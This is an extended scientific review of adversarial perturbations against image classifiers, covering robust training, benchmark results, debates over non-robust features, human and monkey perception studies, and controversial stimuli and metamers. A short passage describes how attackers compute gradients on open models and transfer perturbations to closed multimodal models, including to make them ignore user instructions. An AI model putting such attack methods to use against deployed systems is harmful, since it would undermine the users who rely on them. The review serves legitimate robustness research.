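Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that convolutional networks usually have this weakness even before training, when their weights are random. With a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step can reverse such a network's choice between two categories. For typical images, the step's overall size is a constant times 1/√*n* of the image's size, where *n* is the number of values in the image. With 150,528 values, 1/√*n* is about 0.26%. The proof covers networks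 of fixed depth and excludes ReLU, a simple function used in many standard networks. It doesn't show that trained networks fail for the same reason.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when someone perturbs the image. For each batch of training images, an algorithm computes perturbations that mislead the network in its current state. It then adjusts the network so that the perturbed images get their correct labels, and repeats the process with new perturbations. In mathematical terms, it looks for connection strengths *θ* that minimise the average of

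max *J*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*), over all *δ* within the budget.

Finding the small change that most increases the network's loss is too hard, so researchers approximate it with one or more gradient steps. Goodfellow and colleagues used one step and trained on ordinary and perturbed digits in equal measure. The error rate on perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training with two kinds of random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. Random changes rarely point in a harmful direction, so the network learns little from them.

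Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after an attacker has searched for a harmful perturbation within the budget. AutoAttack, the usual test, runs four attack methods and counts an image as correct only if all four fail. The result is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where these did not.

Reznik and colleagues compared people with several models, including Swin-L, a vision transformer trained adversarially with changes of at most four brightness steps (4/255). On a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, even this strong model's score fell from 79.7% without perturbations to 62.3% under AutoAttack with the same limit.

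Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models. They exclude some defences, including those that rely on randomness, because these often make harmful perturbations harder to find without making the model much more stable. The table shows their four leading ImageNet models at 4/255, with two versions of ResNet-50 for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Robust accuracy |
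|---|---|---|
| MIMIR Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| Swin-L, standard adversarial training | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| MixedNUTS, a combination of two networks | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The second row appears to be the same Swin-L that Reznik and colleagues tested. A score of 62.3% on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about three points, so the two figures are compatible. The differences among the top four are also too small to matter much.

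The third row shows why robust accuracy is only an upper limit. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks MeanSparse Swin-L first, with 62.12% under AutoAttack. The score in the table is lower, probably because RobustBench's leaderboard lists the AutoAttack result and the lowest score from any known attack separately. For a MeanSparse model on another set of images, a further attack reduced the score from 44.78% to 42.25%.

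The ranking also lags behind published results, since its newest model dates from 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on ImageNet after training a very large model on web-scale data. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% under AutoAttack using computer-generated training images. However, *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that generated training images can closely resemble the test images, and that training on the most similar 1% of them can work about as well as training on all of them. Some models trained on generated images may therefore be less robust on new photographs than their scores suggest.

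Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with conventionally trained networks of the same design and found that the robust ones were 8.5 points less accurate on average. A network that is stable against changes within a budget may not be stable against other changes. Croce and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary network classified 74.4% of small images correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three robust models classified only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. They add that adversarial training helps on average across the collection of distortions that includes this fog. In the 2021 comparison with people, by contrast, it made networks worse.

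RobustBench ranks only image classifiers, so it has no figures for multimodal models. These models are generally vulnerable too, because they process images with similar neural networks. Anyone who can download a model can compute its gradients and attack it directly. With a closed commercial model, an attacker can compute the perturbation on an open model and hope that it also works on the target, which is less reliable. No single score summarises how well multimodal models resist attacks, because attacks can have different aims, such as changing one word of a description or making the model ignore the user's instructions.

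### From a wrong label to "it does not see the object"

Goodfellow and colleagues drew a broad conclusion from these failures. They suggested that even the most accurate classifiers had not learned the concepts that determine the correct label, and compared them to a Potemkin village, a row of false fronts that looks like a real village from the road. Their suggestion can be turned into an argument with four premises:

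1. A network labels a photograph of a cat correctly.
2. A change too small for people to notice makes it give a confident wrong label.
3. The cat and everything people can see of it are the same in both pictures.
4. An observer that saw the cat would base its answer on what is visible of the cat, so its answer would not change.

The conclusion is that the network did not see the cat, even when its label was right.

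The first two premises describe measurements. The third is true only of what people notice, because the network receives the whole change. The human eye may be too imprecise to detect changes that would otherwise affect people too, and under some conditions such changes do influence people's answers.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. People misjudge the length of lines in visual illusions, but nobody concludes that they can't see the lines. A defender of the argument could reply that illusions are special cases, whereas an attacker can find a harmful change for almost any photograph, as the ordinary ResNet-50's score of 0% shows. That reply is fair, and it establishes that the network's answers depend on something people don't use. But a network could use both the shape of a cat's ears and a faint pattern in the pixels. A perturbation that reversed the pattern might outweigh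 the ears, even if the ears had contributed to the original answer. The conclusion therefore also requires the claim that the network used nothing visible to people, which the failures alone do not support.

The argument is also of little use for judging robust models. Swin-L keeps its correct answer on about 60% of photographs, and it would be strange to infer that it sees the objects in those photographs but not in the rest. Whether such a model classifies images as people do is a separate question.

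### Perturbations that carry real information

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that much of what networks rely on but people don't notice is useful for classifying images. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. With two categories, coded as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) over images *x* is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the right category. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst possible change within the budget. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong category.

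Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. To find out whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures that seemed to have the wrong labels:

1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and chose another category, such as "cat".
2. They computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network call the dog a cat.
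3. They stored the perturbed picture, which still looked like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on a whole set of such pictures.
5. They tested the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

One version of the experiment used new categories chosen at random. In the other, the new category depended on the original one, so that every dog might become a "cat" and every cat a "deer". The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. A repeat of the experiment used a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader categories.

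| Training images | Correct on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Correct on ordinary restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person who learned from these pictures would conclude that "cat" means something that looks like a dog, and would do badly at recognizing real cats. The new networks did much better than guessing, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the new category.

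The result also helps explain why perturbations made for one network often mislead others. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to mislead one network, and a smaller network misread 20.3% of them. Larger random noise caused it no errors. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that separate networks learn many of the same non-robust features. They trained five network designs on images perturbed using a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's perturbations misled most often.

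### Objections to Ilyas and colleagues

Gabriel Goh pointed out that a perturbation may also slightly strengthen robust features of the new category, which would give the new network some visible evidence to learn from. Goh found that this leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy when the new labels were random. It is a poor explanation of the 43.7%, because in that version the robust features consistently pointed to the wrong category.

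Preetum Nakkiran raised a different objection by making adversarial perturbations that did not work on other networks. A new network trained on images with these perturbations did not learn to classify ordinary images, so some perturbations fool a network without using predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim that non-robust features are one cause of networks' vulnerability to adversarial perturbations, and that the vulnerability will persist as long as networks can use those features.

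Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an image that misled the original also changed the copies' answers. If it did, they took the perturbation to rely on features of the data; otherwise, they called the perturbation a bug, meaning a blind spot of one network.

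The two kinds behaved differently when the researchers slightly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the images. Ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of images designed not to mislead the copies went back to the correct label. On CIFAR-10, bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks when only very small changes to the images were allowed. When larger changes were allowed, most attacks used predictive features. Crawford and colleagues think that the two kinds lie on a continuum. Their method assumes that copies of a network learn much the same features, which may not be true of every network design.

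In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images to keep mainly the features a robust model uses, and found that ordinary training on them produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this and tested at a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the altered images still contained non-robust features, so removing such features from a training set is much harder than it seemed from the original experiment.

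### Artefacts that may still be informative

The test photographs in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments came from the same collections as the training photographs. A pattern that predicts "cat" throughout CIFAR-10 could therefore come from the way people collected or shrank the pictures, rather than from cats themselves.

In 2020 Buckner proposed that some of these patterns may be artefacts, meaning that they arise from the interaction between an object and the system that records or processes it. In lens flare, for example, light scattering inside the camera produces bright rings in a photograph. The rings can be mistaken for real objects, but someone who understands how they form can use them to work out where the light came from. Similarly, the pitch of a siren seems to fall as an ambulance passes, although the siren itself hasn't changed, and the size of the fall indicates the ambulance's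 speed.

On this account, a network that relies on such a pattern has not necessarily made a mistake or discovered a hidden property of cats. To decide whether it has done either, researchers would first need to know how the pattern arises and when it can be trusted. An unfamiliar clue can still carry information about the object, which weakens the argument that the network does not see it. But a clue that four brightness steps can reverse is unreliable whenever someone has a reason to tamper with the image.

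One objection to Buckner's account is that the same patterns work across different network designs, which suggests that they belong to the images and not to any one network's processing. But these networks share training data and methods, so they could share artefacts too. Calling the patterns artefacts also explains little without a way to tell artefacts from real properties. Finally, the account does not cover the bugs that Crawford and colleagues describe, which seem to carry no information about the object.

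Testing the networks trained on perturbed images on new photographs, taken with other cameras and processed differently, would help settle the question. If their accuracy fell much more than that of ordinary networks, the patterns would probably be artifacts of the original collection, but if it stayed high, the patterns would more likely be related to the objects themselves or to something common to all digital photographs of them.

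## Whether adversarial images also affect people

Adversarial tests count a model's changed answer as an error because they assume that people still see the original object. Researchers had hardly tested this assumption on people before 2018. It has held up fairly well for small image changes computed on ordinary networks, but not for some changes computed on robust models.

### Flashed images

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations for ten networks at once, because a change that misleads several networks is more likely to mislead another one, and perhaps a person. Firestone cites this experiment, which used a model retina, as species-fair. The limit on the size of the perturbations was 32/255, eight times the usual limit in ImageNet tests, so people could see them.

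Thirty-eight people classified images by choosing between two options, such as cat and dog or spider and snake. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of masks. Some images had no perturbation, some had one designed to push networks toward the wrong option, and some had the same perturbation flipped upside down. A flipped perturbation is just as strong but hardly affects networks. If perturbations caused errors only by making the images noisier, both versions should have caused the same number of errors.

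People made more errors with the upright version. Each person did up to three of the two-way tasks, and accuracy was lower with the upright version in 61 of the 91 resulting comparisons. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) has identical numbers of participants and appears to report the same experiment. It gives the increase in the error rate as 4 to 9 percentage points.

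An upright perturbation might still cause more errors just because it lines up with the object and hides the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog. Elsayed and colleagues partly addressed this by showing, in some trials, an object that was neither of the two options, with a perturbation of 40/255 aimed at one of them. People chose the targeted option more than half the time, which hiding parts of the object would not explain.

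Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their images misled only people who were short of time. However, Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, and people still made slightly more errors with the upright version (13.5%, compared with 8.9%). They accept that hidden details may explain part of the original effect.

### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can predict a network's mistakes. In most of their eight experiments, they told people that a machine had given each picture a label, which was sometimes surprising, and asked them to work out the label. Five experiments used unrecognisable images, such as a golden blob that AlexNet labels "bagel". The others used altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and 3D models with an altered surface.

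The researchers mainly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the network on average.

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
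| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Guess the machine's answer from 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight images of static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

In the tasks with 48 labels, a person who matched the network on at least two of the 48 pictures counted as above chance, as did half of those with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that by this method, 45% of blindfolded people would seem to agree with the network. None of the 335 participants matched it on half of the pictures or more. Still, people agreed with the network about five times as often as chance predicts, so they were not simply guessing.

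Dujmović and colleagues changed the answer options to find out what people were relying on. One picture, which the network labels "volcano", contains a glowing orange curve. People who had to choose between "volcano" and three random labels could rule out anything that isn't orange or glowing. That strategy no longer helped when the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten pictures, agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with competing ones, close to the 25% expected by chance.

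Agreement was bound to fall somewhat, because the researchers had picked the competing labels to suit the pictures. But the network had assigned its label with over 99% confidence, from 1,000 options that included those competing labels. People seem to have noticed a colour or curve that fits several objects, while the network classified the picture as a clear example of one.

Agreement depended on the choice of pictures too. When Dujmović and colleagues replaced the ten pictures with the least convincing ones the same algorithm had made for those categories, agreement fell below chance. They also made new images of static that two networks labelled confidently, and people did no better than chance on any of them.

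None of these experiments used faint perturbations that cover a whole photograph. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could guess the network's label for such images. They suggest that the eye may be too coarse to detect the change, in which case people's failure would reveal little about how they recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the limits of eyesight can't be the main explanation for adversarial images in general, since networks also make strange errors when an object's colour or pose changes, which people can easily see.

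### Choices with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues used faint perturbations of whole photographs. People viewed two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they wanted, then said which looked more like a cat, for example, whether or not the photograph contained one. In one experiment, the researchers perturbed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked either which looked more like a cat or which looked more like a truck. Someone who always picked the sharper version would give the same answer to both questions and score 50% overall.

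About 390 people took part in each of three such experiments, with perturbation limits from 2/255 to 16/255. In all three, people chose the version that networks favoured more often than chance, by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points on average, and the effect grew with the size of the perturbation. At 2/255, in the cat and truck experiment and others like it, people chose the favoured version 52% of the time. A network not used to compute the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. If both chose at random whenever the perturbation had no influence, it influenced people on about 4% of trials and the network on about 71%.

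Adversarial perturbations therefore do affect people, but the effect is tiny and appeared only when people directly compared two versions of an image. When they classified perturbed images one at a time, they made few errors, even at 16/255.

People may be responding to faint traces of shape. Perturbations computed on a vision transformer contained more edges than those computed on a convolutional network, and people more often judged the transformer's version to be closer to the target category. This fits the earlier finding by Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations can contain patterns typical of the target category.

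### Guesses, choices and percepts

Zhou and Firestone showed that people can often guess a network's label, but they may do this by reasoning about colours and curves. Veerabadran and colleagues showed that a perturbation can bias people's choices when the rest of the picture gives them no reason to prefer either answer. Neither result shows that a perturbation changes what people see.

Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. People might agree on which of two clouds is more doglike without mistaking either for a dog. It would be better evidence of a changed percept if people answered "dog" when shown an altered picture of a cat, even though they could easily recognise the original and "cat" was an available answer. Elsayed and colleagues made the correct answer available, but they showed the images so briefly that people also made mistakes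 on unaltered ones.

### Changes that alter what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much stronger effects by computing the changes on robust models. They used four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training of different strengths. Online, 119 people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and chose from nine categories such as dog, frog and insect. They had no time limit for answering.

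The researchers limited the total length of the change instead of the change to each value. This length, called the *l*₂ norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

‖*δ*‖₂ = √( *δ*₁² + *δ*₂² + … + *δₙ*² )

Here *n* is 150,528, the number of values in the image, and each value lies between 0 and 1. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The main results are for changes of length 30, or about 20/255 per value. Random changes of that length don't stop people from recognising objects.

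At this length, changes computed on the ordinary network had little effect on people. With changes computed on the most effective robust model, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The correct answer was always available, so a shortage of options can't explain these results. Nor can viewing time, since the disruption was much the same at 100 and 800 milliseconds.

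The main objection is that the changes were large enough to add parts of another object to the image. An earlier paper on monkeys, which Lee and DiCarlo also worked on, had dismissed human experiments that used changes with lengths above about 20 for this reason. At that size, pasting in a small picture of something else can mislead people. Gaziv and colleagues showed that blending in a photograph from the target category, within the same limit, had no effect. But blending spreads the change over the whole image, so it is a weaker test than pasting.

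It is also debatable whether these people were wrong. If nearly everyone sees a crab in an altered photograph of a dog, the picture arguably now shows a crab. Researchers normally keep the original label because people still see the original object, but that reason no longer applies once people change their answers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a change of this size can alter an image's category than that people make the same mistakes as networks.

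### Sensitive neurons in monkeys

The earlier monkey paper had given a reason to look for such changes. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex. They fitted a network to the recorded responses, used it to compute the change to each image that should most affect a given site, and showed the monkey the changed images. They then refitted the network to the new responses and repeated the process over six days.

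To compare the monkey's neural sites with the units of a network, the researchers divided the largest change in each one's response by its normal variation across ordinary photographs. By this measure, the sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those of two robust models. The sites could be more sensitive than this, because the researchers had only an approximate model of them.

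A change with an average length of about 4 was enough to make a site respond to its least preferred category as strongly as it normally did to its most preferred one. At a length of 10, the response was well above that level.

It is unclear how perception can be stable if the neurons behind it are not. Guo and colleagues suggest that perception may be less stable than it seems, or that the brain corrects errors by combining signals from many neurons. Both could be true. Gaziv and colleagues found that altering images can change people's answers, but their main results depended on far larger image changes than those that affected single sites. Guo and colleagues also computed each image change to affect one site, which may have left most others nearly unaffected.

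In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a model to compute subtle image changes that would raise the activity of chosen neural sites, alone or in combination, without disturbing the rest. They ran six experiments with three monkeys, typically recording from about ten sites. In the tests that targeted combinations, activity rose in the intended direction by an average of 2.7 times its normal spread, about two and a half times the size of the side effects.

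The model predicted even stronger effects and fewer side effects than the monkeys' brains showed, so it is still an imperfect guide. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen, so the experiment doesn't show whether the images looked different to them.

### How large a change is too large

An adversarial test needs a limit on changes that is small enough to preserve the image's category, but researchers often describe the limit as a change that people can't see. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested whether people can see such changes by showing 330 people 50 bird photographs each and asking whether each photograph had been altered. They nearly always missed changes of 1/255, but most noticed changes of 4/255, and over 80% noticed changes of 8/255. The participants had seen examples and knew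 what to look for, so a casual viewer would probably notice less. People can also notice a change without being misled by it, as when they see grain all over a photograph and still recognise the bird.

The next table puts the human and monkey results on one scale, for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Where researchers limited the change to each value, the length is calculated as if every value changed by the maximum allowed.

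| Change per value | Length | Reported effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7/255 | 1 | People can't tell whether an image has changed (51% correct, chance 50%) | Guo and colleagues |
| 2/255 | 3 | Choices between two versions shift from 50% to 52% | Veerabadran and colleagues |
| 2.6/255 | 4 | A neural site responds to its least preferred category as to its favourite | Guo and colleagues |
| 4/255 | 6 | Most people notice the change | Redgrave and Czajka |
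| 8/255 | 12 | Over 80% of people notice it | Redgrave and Czajka |
| 20/255 | 30 | About 90% of answers no longer name the original category | Gaziv and colleagues (2023) |
| 32/255 | 49 | 4 to 9 points more errors after a brief flash | Elsayed and colleagues |

The effect on people depends heavily on which model the researchers used to make the images. The largest image changes in the table came from networks without adversarial training and caused few extra errors, whereas smaller changes from a robust model altered most answers.

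This matters for benchmarks, because attacks on the best robust models may produce images that mislead people too. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide, and perturbations within the usual limit of 8/255. Their best model had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so it misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 images in the AutoAttack test. Three people labelled those 2,629 images, first with the perturbation and then without.

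On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the perturbed images correctly, roughly 25 percentage points lower than for the originals. If people labelled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. From many training runs, the researchers had separately estimated that networks would reach only around 90% even with unlimited training data. The match is suggestive, but it could partly be a coincidence because the human figure depends on which model the attack targeted.

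Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the perturbed images as invalid because the original label no longer fitted. An image counted as valid if at least two of four observers (the three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. A model that saw every image as people do would therefore score only about 92.7% on this test. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, but over 70% of its errors were on valid images.

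The estimate is rough because all three people belonged to the research team. They also misidentified about a tenth of the unperturbed originals, so some of the 727 images may have been unclear even before they were perturbed. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, gives two further examples with perturbations within 8/255: a house that a lecture audience took for a road and a sea that it took for a mountain. The audience had only a few labels to choose from, and two examples are too few to estimate how common such cases are.

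It is unclear how often this happens on ImageNet, where the images are much larger and the usual limit is 4/255. That limit allows a perturbation with a length of about 6, a fifth of the length in the main results of Gaziv and colleagues, so changes of category are probably rare. The best models in RobustBench's ranking fail on roughly 40% of the photographs, and most of these failures are therefore likely to be genuine errors.

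### Attacking a person without a gradient

An attacker with full access to a network can compute its gradient, but nobody can do this with a person. One could try to estimate the gradient by changing one value in the image at a time and recording the person's answers. A single estimate for an image with 150,528 values would take about 92 hours at the pace of the 16-icon experiment, which had 1,280 trials in a 47-minute session. Changing one value would also almost never change an answer, and the person would soon memorize the picture.

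Researchers compute image changes on a model and test whether they also work on people. If the changes fail, either people are stable or the model is a poor guide to human vision. Changes computed on robust models worked on people, while changes of the same size computed on ordinary networks had only weak effects, which had once looked like evidence that people are stable. The human results are therefore lower limits on how sensitive people are, whereas a network's robust accuracy is measured using attacks with full access to the network.

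With better models, researchers would probably find stronger effects. In the monkey experiment by Guo and colleagues, the smallest changes had 2.7 times as much effect on the sixth day as on the second, because the researchers kept refitting their model to the neurons. They suggest a similar experiment with people, refitting the model to their answers after each round.

Networks also seem more stable when an attacker has no access to them, since changes computed on one network often fail on another. Gaziv and colleagues made their comparison fairer by testing the changes on a second network with the same design and type of training but a different random start. People needed a change about twice as large as this network did for the same disruption. The comparison still favours people, because the second network is far more like the first than a person is.

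Researchers don't know whether an unnoticeable change to an ordinary photograph could make people misname it when they can look for as long as they like. They haven't found such a change, but they have tested only changes chosen using their models.

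## Images optimised to set models against people

Two classifiers that label nearly every test image correctly must also give nearly the same answers. If each gets 98% of 1,000 photographs right, each makes 20 errors, so their labels can differ on at most 40 photographs. An experimenter who showed people 100 of these photographs at random could expect the classifiers to differ on no more than about four, too few to tell which is the better model of human vision.

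Two classifiers that agree on ordinary photographs may still work quite differently. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a network that separates pets from wild animals by the traces the camera leaves in the picture. This works because owners photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. The network would look perfectly human-like on ordinary photographs.

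*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks of the same design, trained for different tasks such as identifying people, naming objects, or working out a face's shape and lighting. In three experiments, 864 people arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces in each pair looked. On randomly chosen computer-generated faces seen from the front, no network predicted people's arrangements significantly better than any other. On pairs of such faces optimised to make the networks' predictions conflict, four of the networks clearly beat the other two. Ordinary images can also separate the networks if they vary widely. On random photorealistic faces, the network trained to identify people in real photographs beat all five others.

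### Controversial stimuli

A controversial stimulus is an image optimised so that two models confidently give different answers. Researchers then show it to people to see which model's answer is closer to theirs.

To make one, a researcher picks two models and assigns each a category, such as "lion" (A) for model 1 and "race car" (B) for model 2. A program then searches for the image *x* that minimises

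loss(*x*) = −log *f*₁(A | *x*) − log *f*₂(B | *x*)

Here *f*₁(A | *x*) is the probability model 1 gives to category A, and *f*₂(B | *x*) is the probability model 2 gives to category B. If both probabilities are 0.99, the loss is about 0.02. If model 1 gives "lion" a probability of 0.99 but model 2 gives "race car" only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The loss is low only when both models give their assigned categories a high probability.

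Suppose model 1 labels an image "lion" and model 2 labels it "race car". A person who answers "lion" agrees with model 1 and contradicts model 2. Any clear answer counts against at least one of the models, and an answer that is neither "lion" nor "race car" counts against both. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte says that researchers usually find all their current models to be wrong.

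Unlike an adversarial test, this method doesn't require the researcher to assume a correct label in advance, because people supply the answer afterwards.

### Digits and small photographs

Golan and colleagues first tried the method on handwritten digits. They made images for every pair of nine models and every pair of digits. Thirty people saw 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits. They could give several digits a high rating, or none.

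Most of the models were discriminative (trained only to pick labels). Images made to set two of these against each other usually looked meaningless to people, although one model confidently detected a 3 and the other a 7. Extra training on pictures that were not digits did not fix this. A generative model, which chose the digit that best accounted for the image, best predicted people's ratings.

A second experiment used seven models and the ten categories of CIFAR-10. Sixty people took part, in two groups that saw different sets of 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones. The best model combined discriminative and generative training. A purely discriminative network of the same design did worse than this hybrid and two robust models. The hybrid also refined each image in 20 steps before answering, so the training goal was not the only difference between it and the discriminative network.

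No model in either experiment reached the noise ceiling, the limit set by disagreement between people. The ranking also changed when only ordinary images were considered. Discriminative models then predicted people's ratings of digits better than the winning generative model did, and a network first trained on ImageNet was best on photographs. A human-like model should predict people's ratings best on both ordinary and optimised images, so these experiments support generative training but don't show that any of the models sees as people do.

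### Model metamers

A model metamer is an image optimised to produce the same internal activity in a model as a natural image, whatever it looks like to a person. The word "metamer" comes from research on colour vision, where it refers to lights that have different mixtures of wavelengths but look identical because they have the same effect on the eye.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers in three steps:

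1. They recorded the activity of one layer of a network in response to a photograph, for example of a dog.
2. They fed the network an image of random noise.
3. They adjusted the noise, using the gradient, until the layer's activity closely matched the activity for the dog.

Later layers receive only this layer's output, so they also respond almost identically, and the network labels the metamer "dog". If the network ignored only the differences that people ignore when recognising a dog, people would also recognise the metamer as a dog.

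Twenty-two people sorted metamers from five standard networks into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs. People recognised progressively fewer from later layers, and at the last layers they did hardly better than guessing. The networks still labelled these images as reliably as the originals. Results were similar for networks trained on much larger collections, trained without labels, or trained on photographs repainted to reduce reliance on texture.

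The pattern was the same for hearing. The researchers made metamers of speech for two networks that recognise spoken words. Twenty people listened to two-second clips and tried to pick out the word spoken in the middle of each clip from a list of 793. Metamers made from late layers sounded like noise, and people could rarely identify the word.

Adversarial training made the visual metamers easier for people to recognise in every network tested, while training with random changes of the same size did not. People still recognised late-layer metamers from robust networks less well than natural images. Across 25 robust networks, robustness did not correlate significantly with people's recognition of the metamers (correlation 0.31).

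The researchers also showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which mostly failed to recognise those from the late layers of standard networks. Metamers that other networks recognised well were generally the ones that people recognised well. Much of the mismatch with people therefore seems to be specific to each network. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) support this reading in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. They matched a single image to the late layers of four convolutional networks at once, and other networks could recognise the result, whereas they could not recognise metamers of single networks. The study did not measure recognition by people.

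The metamer test is better at ruling models out than at confirming them. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that simply copied its input would pass without recognising anything, because its only metamer would be the original image.

### Four robust classifiers and 60 people

Reznik and colleagues used controversial stimuli to test whether robust models sort images into categories as people do. They chose two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L.

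Golan and colleagues had earlier set robust models against each other by adjusting pixels directly, but people could not recognise many of the resulting images. Such images are a less direct test because classifiers learn to tell categories apart, not to tell objects from non-objects. Reznik and colleagues therefore generated every image with BigGAN, which turns a list of numbers into something resembling a photograph. Their search varied 130 numbers, two of which set the mixture of the two categories. In each of up to 500 rounds, it tried 22 candidates and moved towards those with the lowest loss.

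The eight categories were four animals (indigo bird, tailed frog, golden retriever and lion) and four vehicles (container ship, garbage truck, race car and military plane). The two models in a pair can be assigned different categories in 8 × 7 = 56 ways. For each of these combinations and each of the six pairs of models, the researchers kept the three most controversial pictures, ranking them by the lower of the two models' probabilities for their assigned categories. This gave 56 × 6 × 3 = 1,008 pictures.

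Each of the 60 participants judged 168 pictures with no time limit. They chose between the two categories assigned to each picture and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They did not know that the categories came from two models.

### The noise ceiling, step by step

If eight of the ten people who judged a picture chose "lion" and two chose "race car", a model that gives one answer per picture can match at most eight of them, a score of 80%. Reznik and colleagues estimated an upper and a lower bound for this limit. For the upper bound, they predicted each person's answer from the majority answer of all ten people, including that person. For the lower bound, they used only the other nine.

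In the example, both bounds are 80%. For each person who chose "lion", seven of the other nine people chose it too, so the majority answer among those nine matches that person's choice. The majority answer is also "lion" for the two people who chose "race car", so it is wrong for both of them.

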